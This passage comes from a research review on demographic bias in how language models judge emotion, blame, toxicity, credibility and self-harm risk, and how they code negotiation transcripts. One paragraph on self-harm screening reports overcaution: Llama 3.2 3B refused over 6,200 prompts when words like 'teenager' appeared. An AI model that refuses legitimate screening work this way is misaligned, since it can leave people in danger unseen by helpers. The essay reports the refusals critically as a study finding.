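| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
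| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, one standard deviation across the racial pairs was about 15 points, so its gap of 1.73 standard deviations is roughly 27 points on the 100-point scale, a very large difference for the same event. The much bigger Llama 3.1 70B had small gaps. Its gap for religion, like Mistral's, is within the range that chance would produce.

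Some of the gaps follow real conflicts. Among nationalities, the smaller Llama gave its lowest estimates when a Palestinian observer judged an Israeli, and its estimates dipped similarly when a Ukrainian observer judged a Russian. People show empathy gaps too, so the model may be imitating a biased observer quite accurately. Whether this is a fault depends on whether users want the model to reproduce that bias.

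### Why playing a person is not the same as interpreting one

A persona study keeps the event the same and changes only the identity the model is told to adopt. The prompt also instructs the model to take that identity seriously. One of the wordings in *Angry Men, Sad Women* calls it "critical" to stay true to the role's "characteristics and attributes". A model that gave identical answers as a man and as a woman would arguably be failing to follow its instructions. Because the prompt doesn't describe a particular woman, the model has to rely on how text portrays women in general.

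The task is different for the marketplace seller from the first section. The model has her message to interpret, and her name is one detail among many words, which nobody has asked the model to consider. A model could have a strong stereotype of how "a woman" would feel and still make little use of it when it has a real message to interpret.

The results on empathy gaps suggest that the instructions themselves contribute to the gaps. When Hou and colleagues used stricter wording to keep the model in character, the nationality gap in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.40 to 3.78. The stricter wording also reduced how much emotion the model attributed to people overall, with average intensity falling from 44 to 21.

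Persona results matter to anyone who uses personas, for example to simulate customers or to replace human labellers from a particular group. They also help show whether a model reads a text better when told who wrote it. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked five open models how a person with given characteristics would label a text, and tried every combination of the recorded characteristics. On ISEAR events, adding the respondent's age improved Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and Qwen's by 3.8. Llama gained about one point, and only with certain combinations of four or five characteristics. Gemma and DeepSeek got worse with every demographic prompt. Across the study's five tasks, supplying all the characteristics at once generally made results worse, so telling a model more about a person doesn't reliably improve its reading.

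### Changing only the gender of the person described

The gender-swap study by Herbert and colleagues is much closer to what a deployed system does. Its 1,000 captions describe who is in a photograph, what they are doing and where. Six models gave each caption as many of 26 emotion labels as seemed to fit. For each label, a chi-square test compared how often a model gave it to the male and female versions of the captions. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if gender had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

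GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed no significant difference on any emotion. GPT-4o-mini showed one on doubt or confusion, Mistral on pleasure, and LLaMA on both anticipation and sensitivity. No model showed a significant difference on anger or sadness, the emotions in the stereotypes of the angry man and the sad woman. The lowest p-value across all six models was 0.38 for anger and 0.27 for sadness.

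Those four results come from 155 tests. With a threshold of 0.05, chance alone should produce about eight significant results. The strongest result, for anticipation, has a p-value of about 0.004, but a standard correction for 155 tests would require one below about 0.0003. The paper concludes that most of the models have a significant gender bias for at least one emotion, but its table does not support this and is a useful null result.

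Four is surprisingly few, probably because of the choice of test. The chi-square test treats the male and female captions as unrelated samples, but they are the same captions with a few words changed, so their totals will naturally be closer than those of two random samples. This makes the test less likely to detect a real difference.

### How changed labels can cancel out

There is a more basic problem with comparing totals. Suppose a model labels both versions of 1,000 captions and produces these invented counts.

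| | Woman labelled angry | Woman not labelled angry |
|---|---|---|
| Man labelled angry | 70 | 30 |
| Man not labelled angry | 30 | 870 |

The model labels 100 men and 100 women as angry. The chi-square value is 0 and the p-value is 1, so by this test there is no bias. Yet 60 captions got a different label because of the person's gender. Perhaps the model labels men as angry in offices and women as angry around children, two stereotypes that would not show up in the totals.

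A test designed for paired data, such as McNemar's, compares the two groups of 30 with each other. It would be better at detecting a lean in one direction, but it would find none here either. The relevant number is the 60 changed labels, but it needs a baseline, because a model may change its answer after any small edit. Abdullah and Orji's check with trivial preferences, described in the previous section, is one way to get that baseline. Herbert and colleagues compared totals, so their null result rules out a large overall lean but does not show how many individual readings changed.

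The captions also give a model little to interpret. Software generated them from photographs, gender appears only in words such as "man" and "she", and the people described never speak. The result may not apply to an angry email, which offers much more to interpret.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Herbert and colleagues then tried to remove gender bias from Mistral 7B in four ways. One was to add the sentence "Disregard any gender bias you have" to the prompt. Another was to add a pair of worked examples that showed a woman and a man in the same situation with the same labels. The third was to ask the model to reason step by step. The last was to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They used 100 captions, each in a male and a female version with identical labels.

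| Method | Emotions with a significant gender difference, out of 26 | Labels given to female captions |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 3,008 |
| Instruction to disregard bias | 1 (borderline) | 3,192 |
| Worked examples | 5 | 5,204 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 8,711 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 5,739 |

The paper recommends fine-tuning over prompting. Fine-tuning reduced the number of emotions with a significant gender difference from one to none, but this isn't evidence of improvement, because about one in 26 would be significant by chance. The comparison with worked examples is more informative, because both methods made the model give far more labels than before, which makes differences easier to detect. The worked examples produced five significant differences, while fine-tuning produced none and left mostly tiny gaps between the genders. So fine-tuning made the totals more even than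 that particular prompt did. Surprisingly, examples showing equal treatment seem to have made treatment less equal. This happened with only one model and one pair of examples, but it is a reason to test such prompts before relying on them.

A further experiment shows how easily fine-tuning can change how a model interprets emotion. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men, then gave both the same 1,000 captions with gender removed. The copy trained on women used "suffering" 79 times and "disquietment" 76 times, while the copy trained on men used them 20 and 188 times. The two training sets described different scenes as well as different genders, so gender may not be the cause. But both copies could pass a swap test, since each might treat men and women alike, and people would still get quite different labels depending on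 which copy a company had bought.

### Anger in African American English

The results for dialect are much less reassuring. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) took 2.7 million tweets sent from the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014 and scored each for features of African American English (AAE), such as "ain't", habitual "be" and a missing "is" (as in "She a nurse"). They then drew a sample of 875 tweets, about half of which had high scores.

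Twelve people labelled the emotions in the sample. For the tweets high in AAE, the researchers used only the labels of ingroup annotators, who belong to the community whose language they are labelling. This keeps outsiders' labels from hiding a model's false positives, a problem raised in the first section.

Four models performed well enough to compare. SpanEmo and RobertaGo are older, smaller language models trained specifically to label emotion. Latimer is a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on oral histories, folk tales and community publications.

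| Model | Average false positive rate for anger | Rate on AAE divided by rate on other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 |
| RobertaGo | 15% | 2.3 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 |

SpanEmo wrongly found anger in 60% of tweets in African American English (AAE) and 25% of other tweets. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer mistakes, but the ratio between its error rates for the two groups was the largest of any model. Its figures imply false positive rates of very roughly 20% for AAE tweets and 7% for others. It also missed joy four times as often in AAE tweets. A mood dashboard built on it would therefore make AAE speakers look angrier and less happy.

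The 60% rate, and the 25% rate for other tweets, are high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of 0.05 or more, which is a very low threshold. A deployer who set a higher threshold would get fewer false positives in both groups, and the ratio between the groups could change too. GPT-4o-mini output labels directly, without a threshold, and still showed the gap.

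Dorn and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek's small model out of the comparison of false positives because both performed too badly for their errors to be worth comparing. Only 19% of Llama's emotion labels were right, and it found 21% of the emotions present. DeepSeek's model did no better. The study therefore provides no evidence that either model is fair.

### Swearing and the anger label

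Part of the explanation appears to be swearing that isn't hostile. The features in the study include the reclaimed n-word and compounds with "-ass", as in "some random-ass bar", which speakers often use for emphasis or humour. Dorn and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each feature went with the emotion labels that people and models chose. (The figures are average sizes of the effect across emotions.)

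| Labels from | Reclaimed n-word | "-ass" compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ingroup annotators | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Other annotators | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Models | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The models relied on both features more than ingroup annotators did, though the difference is small for the n-word. All the dialect features together accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation in anger labels, so profanity explains only part of that variation. Ingroup annotators generally reported more emotion than outgroup annotators did, except for disgust in AAE tweets. The models agreed more with outgroup annotators on joy, anger and disgust.

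Prompting the generative models with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, some of it written by AAE speakers, barely affected their accuracy. Latimer's extra training lowered the ratio for anger only from 2.8 to 2.6.

### From tweets to neighbourhoods

The researchers also matched the tweets to neighbourhoods. Predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (correlation 0.27) and fell with the share of White residents (−0.51). Both figures are medians across several models, including the two that performed worst. They exclude GPT-4o-mini and Latimer because the researchers could afford to run those on only 2,500 tweets.

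No one labelled the millions of tweets behind these correlations, so the correlations cannot show how much of the predicted anger was wrong. People in some neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about. If a city used SpanEmo to map "public mood", the map would partly reflect where people speak AAE, and the city could not tell from the map which part.

### How far the dialect result reaches

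Only three ingroup annotators labeled tweets for the study, and about a quarter of the AAE tweets have a label from just one of them. The other tweets had more annotators each, which could affect the error rates in ways that are hard to predict. The tweets are more than a decade old and come from one city, and the models are small or old by today's standards.

Unlike the matched guise study, this one did not pair each tweet with a translation, so the AAE tweets may differ in subject as well as dialect. Törnberg used matched texts, and all 19 of his models, some of them much newer, still leaned the same way on anger. His study lacks labels from the writers' own community, which Dorn and colleagues provide. Because each study covers the other's main weakness, the direction of the effect is hard to dismiss, but its size in a current model on current text is still unknown.

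### Nationality and culture

Most of the evidence on nationality also comes from personas. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, gave four small models the ISEAR events and 110 national identities, 22 from each of five United Nations regions. The models answered "shame" more often for Asia-Pacific countries, "fear" and "joy" more often for African ones, and "embarrassment" and "regret" more often for Western European ones. Most of the regional differences were statistically significant, but with more than 800,000 prompts, even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

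The models' explanations are more revealing. When asked to respond as a Chinese person to an argument with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 3B answered "shame" and justified it with Confucian family values. As an American, it answered "anxiety" and wrote about the relationship without mentioning American culture. The same model refused to answer about 6% of prompts for Asia-Pacific identities and under 4% for each of the other regions. For example, it refused to say how it felt as a North Korean even about getting into a crowded bus.

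ISEAR includes respondents from 16 countries, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with what people there had reported. The models' answers often differed from people's reports, especially for negative emotions. Some of the difference may reflect changes in those countries since the survey, which dates from the early 1990s or before. Still, the link between Asian personas and shame also appeared when Okawa and colleagues tested the much larger Llama model with different scenarios, so it is unlikely to be specific to one experiment.

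Results are better when models interpret real people's accounts in different languages. Tak, Gratch and Scherer collected results on 5,636 autobiographical descriptions by English, French and German speakers for *Aware Yet Biased* (2025). According to Tak's *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 predicted the writers' emotions well in all three languages. This is encouraging, although three Western European languages are an easy test of cultural range.

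### Models underestimate people's control

That research was mainly about appraisal, a person's own evaluation of a situation. According to appraisal theory, this evaluation produces the emotion. Two fans whose team is losing may feel differently because one is thinking about the time left to play and the other about the score.

Both models did well on many appraisals but were close to random on control and power, meaning how far a person feels able to influence or cope with what is happening. In a second experiment, their appraisals resembled those of an agreeable, emotionally competent person who feels powerless and dissatisfied with life. Tak warns that a counselling tool with this tendency could reinforce a client's sense of helplessness. Adding personality information to the prompt sometimes helped, but the two models responded differently to the same prompts.

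This tendency applies to everybody, so it isn't social bias on its own, but it could still affect groups unequally. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues point out that a sense of power is part of what separates anger from sadness. Anger implies that a person deserves better and might act on it, while sadness implies that nothing can be done. A model that judges control poorly has little basis for choosing between the two, so a stereotype could determine its choice. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

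*CAREBench* (2026) takes cases where a person and an outside observer evaluated the same situation in opposite ways, and replaces the person's reasoning with the observer's. If the model's emotion label changes as appraisal theory predicts, the label depends at least partly on the reasoning in the text. Repeating the test with names associated with different groups would show whether the label also depends on the group.

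### Which results depend on the task

The results for gender differed greatly between the two tasks. Five models answered "anger" almost twice as often for male personas as for female ones, while six models showed no reliable gender difference in the caption task. The task may not explain the whole difference, because the caption study also used different texts, a fixed list of labels and mostly newer models. The closest to a direct comparison is Mistral 7B, which was tested in both studies in slightly different versions. It had the smallest gender gaps in the persona task and a significant gender difference for one of 26 emotions in the caption task. Isolating the effect of the task would require testing the same current models on both tasks with the same events.

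The link between AAE and anger is the best-supported finding. It appears in real tweets with ingroup labels and in artificial pairs with matched content, and in both small classifiers and large models. Two studies found a link between Asian personas and shame, but only in role-play, so it is too early to assume that models label real Asian writers as ashamed.

If swapping Emily for Greg made no difference in the marketplace, we would therefore still know very little about how the system treats a seller who writes in AAE. The same applies to disputes, where people swear, bargain and hide their feelings, and where a false "anger" label may harm someone more.

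## Do models judge intentions and blame differently by group?

Models judged intentions and blame differently by group in several experiments, though not always against the group one might expect. Ten recent models blamed men more than women for the same misconduct. Most models tested on dialect rated messages in African American English (AAE) as more toxic than the same messages in standard English. A speaker's gender had only small effects on whether models judged the speaker's claim to be true, and the direction of these effects varied between models. All of these results are harder to interpret than those on emotion, because there is often no way to find out what somebody intended.

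### One message, several intentions

Suppose a buyer on the marketplace writes to a seller: "Third time you've cancelled on me. I know where you live now lol. See you Saturday." This could be a threat to turn up and cause trouble, or a joke if the seller has just sent her address for the pickup. The buyer may also be complaining but still want the bicycle.

The words fit all three, so closer reading won't settle the matter. It would help to know whether the two had agreed on Saturday and whether they had joked before. Asking the buyer helps less than it would with emotion, because anyone who meant a threat has a good reason to call it a joke afterwards. Waiting may not help either. A person can mean a threat and never act on it, and if the marketplace blocks the buyer, there will be no Saturday visit to observe. Researchers therefore usually rely on other people's opinions of the message,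 but *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what counts as violent.

A little probability shows how a stereotype can fill the gap. If the wording depends on the writer's intention and not on the name, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{threat} \mid \text{message, name})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{message, name})} = \frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{threat})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{threat} \mid \text{name})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{name})}$$

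The first ratio on the right is the evidence in the message and its context. The second is what the reader assumed before reading anything. Suppose a prejudiced reader starts with a 10% chance of a threat from Greg and a 20% chance from Jamal. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Evidence | First ratio | Greg | Jamal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller had just sent her address and agreed on Saturday | 1/50 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
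| The message alone | 2 | 18% | 33% |
| The message also says "I'm going to hurt you" | 100 | 92% | 96% |

If the marketplace flags anything above 25%, the name changes the outcome only in the middle row. The associations a language model learned from text can serve as the starting assumption, although the model doesn't literally do this calculation. Even an accurate starting assumption would describe other people called Jamal, and a model's assumption comes from what people write about a group, which is a poor substitute for a count of actual threats.

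### Blame for the same misconduct

Blame depends partly on what intention is assumed. Taking money from a shared budget, for example, looks worse if it seems to be an attempt at control than if it seems to be a panicked mistake. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models blame men and women equally for identical behaviour.

The researchers had language models write conflict scenarios with placeholders for the wrongdoer and the victim, and had other models screen the drafts for hints of gender. They turned the 1,298 scenarios that passed into posts in which the wrongdoer describes what happened and asks for advice. They added gender only at the last step. In one scenario, the narrator runs a small beekeeping business with a partner and has spent the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar. One version begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend, and the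 other begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend. A second set of scenarios covers public conflicts, such as stealing credit at work, and gives only the narrator a gender.

Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered both versions in their own words. Gemini 3 Pro then scored every answer on six measures. The table shows the score for male narrators minus the score for female narrators on five of these measures, averaged over the ten models.

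| Measure | Conflicts between partners | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full blame on the narrator (0–100) | +23 | +6 |
| Share of the answer that lectures or accuses | +14 points | +9 points |
| Share that empathises with the narrator | −9 points | −4 points |
| Punitive words | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Severity (1–5) | +0.40 | +0.04 |

In conflicts between partners, the blame score averaged 83 for men and 60 for women. All ten models blamed men more in both kinds of conflict, but the gap in partner conflicts ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37 for ByteDance's Doubao.

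The larger gaps are harder to interpret because the partner scenarios change the victim's gender along with the wrongdoer's. The models may be harsher on men, be more protective of women, or treat the same shove as more dangerous when a man gives it to a woman. Scenarios with same-sex couples could separate these explanations. In the public conflicts, only the narrator's gender changes, so the 6-point gap is the cleaner estimate of how much more the models blame a man. The models gave almost identical severity ratings in those conflicts but still lectured the man more.

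A language model that scores answers could have the same bias as the models that wrote them. When Si and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4 as the scorer, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons, but GPT-5.4 might share the bias. Their check with people is more convincing. Three annotators compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's gender, and on each of four measures their majority judgment matched Gemini's scores in 76% to 83% of pairs.

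The gap tended to shrink as the misconduct became more severe, but it did not disappear. The shrinking is consistent with stereotypes mattering most in unclear cases. Larger Qwen models showed bigger gaps than smaller ones, and reasoning before answering did not reliably reduce the gap.

These results contradict the assumption that bias always disfavours women, and an audit that looked only for harm to women would miss this pattern. The gentler answers aren't simply a benefit to women, though, because the narrator is the wrongdoer. When a woman controls her boyfriend's money, a gentler answer to her gives him weaker support.

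### Do stereotypes come from misjudging minds?

Psychologists call the ability to infer what other people believe, want and feel "theory of mind". Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIST* that a stereotype is a failure of this ability, because the model applies a belief about a group to an individual and gets that person's intentions or abilities wrong. That description fits the reader who suspects Jamal, but the study's two tasks measure something else.

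The first task is a version of Bai and colleagues' word association test, with words such as "charming" and "withdrawn". The second prompts a model to think of a group, describe an object such as a chair, and then label its description as more of a comedy or a tragedy. Neither task contains a person with a belief or a goal, so there is no mental state for the model to get wrong. A test of bias in judging intentions would use a story whose facts establish what somebody wants, change only the person's group, and check whether the model infers a different aim.

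In *MIST*, a study of associations, seven of the eight models linked sociable words to the socially favoured group, with average scores between 0.25 and 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. The eighth, DeepSeek-V3, gave only 17 valid answers out of 1,500. Scores for competence and morality were mostly close to zero.

The comedy task comes close to a null result. The paper treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 77.7% rate of "comedy" for favoured groups as a sign of bias, but the rate for disfavoured groups was 78.0%. Only GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1 differed by more than about one percentage point. (The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.)

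### Hostile and offensive language

Dialect bias in labels for offensive language was well known before anyone used large language models to assign them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the two main studies, both from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English (AAE). Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them. Some of the bias came from the human labellers, who labelled a tweet offensive significantly less often when Sap's team told them its likely dialect.

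Classifiers of this older kind still exist. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested one, toxic-bert, and found that its average toxicity score for AAE was 1.8 times its score for standard English.

Newer models show the same pattern. Törnberg included 20 pairs of short messages that express frustration or confront someone, so they are a reasonable stand-in for messages in a marketplace dispute. Eighteen of his 19 models called the AAE versions toxic more often than the standard English versions, by an average of 9 percentage points. Some models also made serious assumptions about the writers. Given short self-introductions, Llama 4 Maverick linked the writer to prison for 22% of the AAE texts and none of the standard English ones. The mock criminal verdicts in the matched guise study also tended to disfavor AAE speakers.

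Names had far weaker effects. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but by about 1 point on average, and the difference was statistically significant in only one model. Arab names made 18 models slightly less likely to judge a person as angry, the opposite of the stereotype.

Reclaimed slurs provide the closest test of how models judge intention, because the same word can be an attack or an expression of pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on examples of three slurs in use, labelled by members of the affected communities. None of the eight reliably agreed with those labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. The general models and moderation systems performed similarly. The paper also concludes that adding definitions to the prompt cannot give models the judgement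 of context that these cases need.

When a model screens for offensive language, false positives usually matter most, because they get harmless posts removed or their writers suspended. These studies suggest that this happens more often to AAE speakers. With real threats, a miss could be worse, so a marketplace that uses one "hostility" score for both purposes has to accept too many false alarms or too many misses. Toxicity and anger are not threats, however, and none of these experiments measured how often a model misses real threats from each group. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* varies race, age and region in stories of conflict, but it gives these traits to personas that the model adopts, so it tests how a model responds in character, not how it interprets someone else's message.

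### Credibility and deception

In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) gave six models 8,243 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They changed only the speaker's job title, for example from "Assembly Member" to "Assemblyman" or "Assemblywoman", and asked whether the statement was true. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted a false claim about the cost of illegal immigration when the speaker was an assemblyman but rejected it when the speaker was an assemblywoman.

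Swapping a male title for a female one changed between 6.5% and 23.6% of the answers, depending on the model. These raw rates include changes that the models would make even if the prompt stayed the same. Llama 3.2 3B, the least stable model, changed about 23% of its answers whichever two titles the researchers compared, which looks more like general unreliability than a reaction to gender.

Consistent leanings against men or women were much smaller. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B disbelieved men somewhat more often, with effects of at most 0.17 standard deviations. Phi-4 and Qwen 3 leaned negligibly against women, and GPT-4.1 Mini had no significant leaning. The largest difference in error rates between men and women was 2.8 percentage points. Five of the six models were also less stable on true statements than on false ones, so the instability affects speakers more when they are right.

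*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that gender had no systematic effect when models graded explanations and creative writing that carried labels about the author. Age labels had a strong effect, but the models almost never mentioned age in their reasons. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) likewise found that some models consistently favoured older loan applicants. Those models also favoured male applicants, so the small leaning against men in fact-checking does not carry over to lending. The study's human participants showed weaker and less consistent preferences.

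None of this is quite lie detection, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and a fact-checker's rating doesn't show what the speaker knew. Models that judge directly whether someone is lying rely on doubtful clues. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), they tend to treat vagueness, hesitation and filler words as signs of deception, although honest people are often vague because they remember poorly. In one dataset, eight people justified themselves and a model classed them all as deceptive, but three were telling the truth.

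The main concern is wrongly judging an honest person to be lying, since that person may have no other way to prove the point. These clues could make that error more common for some groups, such as people who hesitate because they are speaking a second language. Dialect already appears to affect credibility judgments. In Törnberg's study, 14 of 19 models rated the AAE versions of harmless self-introductions as less credible, and the average gap across all 19 was 14 points.

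### Risk of self-harm

When models assess self-harm risk, the worst error is to miss somebody in danger. Early studies compared models with professionals but did not examine differences between social groups. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* describes one in which ChatGPT-3.5 underestimated the risk of suicide attempts in fictional cases, while ChatGPT-4's estimates were similar to those of mental health professionals.

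In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) added gender, ethnicity and age to mental health texts and tested eight models. On the task they call suicide risk detection, these details changed the accuracy score of Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 14.6 points. Without them, the model scored 59.8 out of 100, comparable to commercial models, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the effect. However, the texts come from a dataset built for recognising everyday sources of stress, so the result is better evidence about distress in general than about suicide.

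The most worrying finding is that Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts on this task. Words such as "minor" and "teenager" could trigger a refusal, presumably because the developers wanted to protect young people. In a system that sorts messages to a helpline, a refusal could mean that nobody sees a teenager's message, unless the software sends every refused message to a person.

Medical studies with larger samples measure a related decision, whether to recommend a mental health assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the description of the patient. The models recommended an assessment for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups. Differences were smaller in *Sociodemographic Bias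 in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, where ten models judged bowel complaints. The odds of the recommendation were 1.5 times as high for Black transgender women as for the control group, and 1.63 times as high for Black patients without housing.

Omar and colleagues found no support in clinical reasoning or guidelines for the differences between groups, although a doctor could defend some extra screening for groups with higher rates of distress. Extra screening is not necessarily the safer mistake, because a patient with a bowel disease is worse off if the model suspects a psychological cause because of who she is.

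A different method gives similar results for race. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) altered a model's internal numbers so that it processed a neutral patient record as if the patient were Black or White. The model then rated Black patients with anxiety as more likely to become depressed. These studies mostly found too much concern for marginalised groups, but they measured assessment recommendations and depression forecasts, which cannot show whether a model would miss suicidal people more often in one group than in another.

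### Stated identity and ways of writing

Most of these experiments used explicit cues to the person's group, such as "I am a man", "Assemblywoman" or a label on a patient's file. In the experiments on African American English, the cue was the dialect of the text. The two kinds of cue can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to compare four ways of signalling a user's race: stating it, giving a first name, including an earlier conversation, and translating the request into African American English (AAE). For each cue, they measured how the answers of three models, including GPT-5.2, shifted from the answers to a request with no cue. Names and stated race produced similar shifts,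 with a correlation of 0.84. The shifts from AAE correlated with those from the other cues at only 0.49.

Which group came out ahead often depended on the cue. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed a clear advantage for Black users and another showed a clear disadvantage. A test using only one cue would have contradicted the result from most cues about a third of the time.

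OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in AAE was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. A model can therefore treat AAE speakers differently without identifying their race, perhaps because it reacts to the grammar or the informal tone. Telling such a model to ignore race may therefore do little.

These were requests for advice, so the figures may not carry over to judgements of intention. They do show a gap in the evidence on self-harm, which comes almost entirely from cases where the writer's identity is stated. A desperate message in AAE might get a different risk score from the same message in standard English, and if a model mistakes the despair for anger, the message could be sent to a moderator instead of a counsellor.

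## How accurate and fair are models in negotiation?

Language models can sort what negotiators say into categories fairly well, but they recognize anger better than other emotions. Researchers have tested the fairness of salary advice on tens of thousands of matched requests, and all four models in the newest study recommended lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men. The main studies of categorization and emotion recognition, however, don't report error rates for separate social groups, so they can't show whether models misread negotiators from some groups more than others.

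### Coding what negotiators did

Researchers who study bargaining record people in simulated negotiations and then code what they said, sorting each sentence into a category such as making an offer, giving a reason or threatening. Coding by hand can take months. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (Friedman, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a long attempt to automate it, using models that are now several generations old.

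The team started with 19 categories and 770 "ideal" sentences, each written to fit one category perfectly. One example is "What is the maximum price you can pay for these materials?", which only asks for the other side's position. Two small models with no special training chose the intended category about 20% of the time. Claude 2, with definitions and example sentences in its prompt, reached 96%. But when the team ran the system on four complete transcripts that people had coded, it matched the human codes only 30% of the time.

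Real negotiators break off mid-sentence, leave things unsaid and refer back to earlier remarks. The marketplace seller's "Pick up by 6 or I sell it to someone else" could be a threat, a comment on timing or a statement of her position, and the human coders would have used the rest of the conversation to decide. The ideal sentences were clear without context, and ChatGPT had written some of them. The test therefore partly measured how well one language model understood another's tidy sentences.

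For the next version, the team switched to a simpler scheme with 13 categories and put five complete human-coded transcripts in the prompt. They also told the model to consider who was speaking and what came before and after each sentence.

| Examples in the prompt | What the model coded | Categories | Match with human codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal sentences | Ideal sentences | 19 | 96% |
| Ideal sentences | 4 full transcripts | 19 | 30% |
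| 5 full transcripts | 70 transcripts of the same simulation | 13 | 73% |
| 5 full transcripts | 12 transcripts of other simulations | 13 | 65% |

Training on real conversation probably explains much of the rise from 30% to 73%, but the later test also used fewer categories, a newer model and different human coders. The team tried five sets of example transcripts and kept the one with the highest match, so 73% is slightly too high. For anyone with their own transcripts, 65% is the better estimate, though the 12 transcripts behind it came from American simulations.

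The model sometimes gave the same sentence different codes on different runs. The software therefore codes every transcript five times and reports a code only if at least three runs agree. A sentence coded as "threat" three times and "information" twice is reported as a threat, with "moderate" consistency. If the codes split two, two and one, the software reports no code and a person decides. This rule removes unstable answers, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

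### Testing the 91% estimate

Friedman and colleagues argue that the model's true accuracy is well above 73%, because some mismatches are the human coders' mistakes. To check, they drew 100 mismatches at random and showed new coders both codes without revealing which was the model's. The new coders preferred the model's code 68% of the time. If every match is correct, and the model is also right in 68% of the mismatches, its accuracy is

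$$0.73 + 0.27 \times 0.68 = 0.91$$

The method would have given a high number almost regardless of what the new coders thought. If they had tossed a coin each time, the result would still have been 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5, or 86.5%. Most of the increase from 73% to 91% therefore comes from assuming that one of the two codes was right. The new coders had to pick one, even if both were wrong.

Nobody rechecked the matches either, though a person and a model can make the same mistake, especially when the model has learned from that person's coding. If one match in ten were wrong, the estimate would fall to 84%.

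The paper's estimated accuracy for the other simulations is 82%. Since (0.82 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.49, the new coders sided with the model in about half of the disagreements, as would be expected by chance. On the familiar simulation, however, independent judges preferred the model's code to the original human one 68% of the time, which is good evidence that the model was at least as reliable as those coders on material like its examples.

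### What an overall match rate can hide

The paper does not break down its match rates by the speaker's gender, race, dialect or first language, so the 73% could hide large differences between groups.

If a model tended to code blunt sentences from second-language speakers as threats, a researcher using it to study who makes threats would find a cultural difference that the model had created. If the original human coders had the same habit, its mistakes would match their labels, and the check on mismatches would miss them.

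For the paper's closest thing to a cross-cultural test, the team translated 27 remarks into Chinese with Google Translate. The model gave 24 of them the same code in both languages. This suggests that the categories still apply after translation, but the remarks came from English speakers, and Chinese negotiators might signal refusal or pressure quite differently.

### Inferring what the other side wants and feels

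Language models recognize that someone has made an offer more easily than they work out what the offer is. *Toward a Better Understanding of the Emotional Dynamics of Negotiation* (Lin, Hale and Gratch, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on transcripts of people dividing up three crates of records, two lamps and a painting. The models recognized types of move, such as an offer or a question about preferences, with an F1 score of 0.75. They identified which items a speaker liked or disliked 67% of the time, but worked out the content of an offer only 31% of the time. Newer models would surely do better, but a vendor's score for recognizing moves or moods is weak evidence of whether a system can tell what the other side has proposed.

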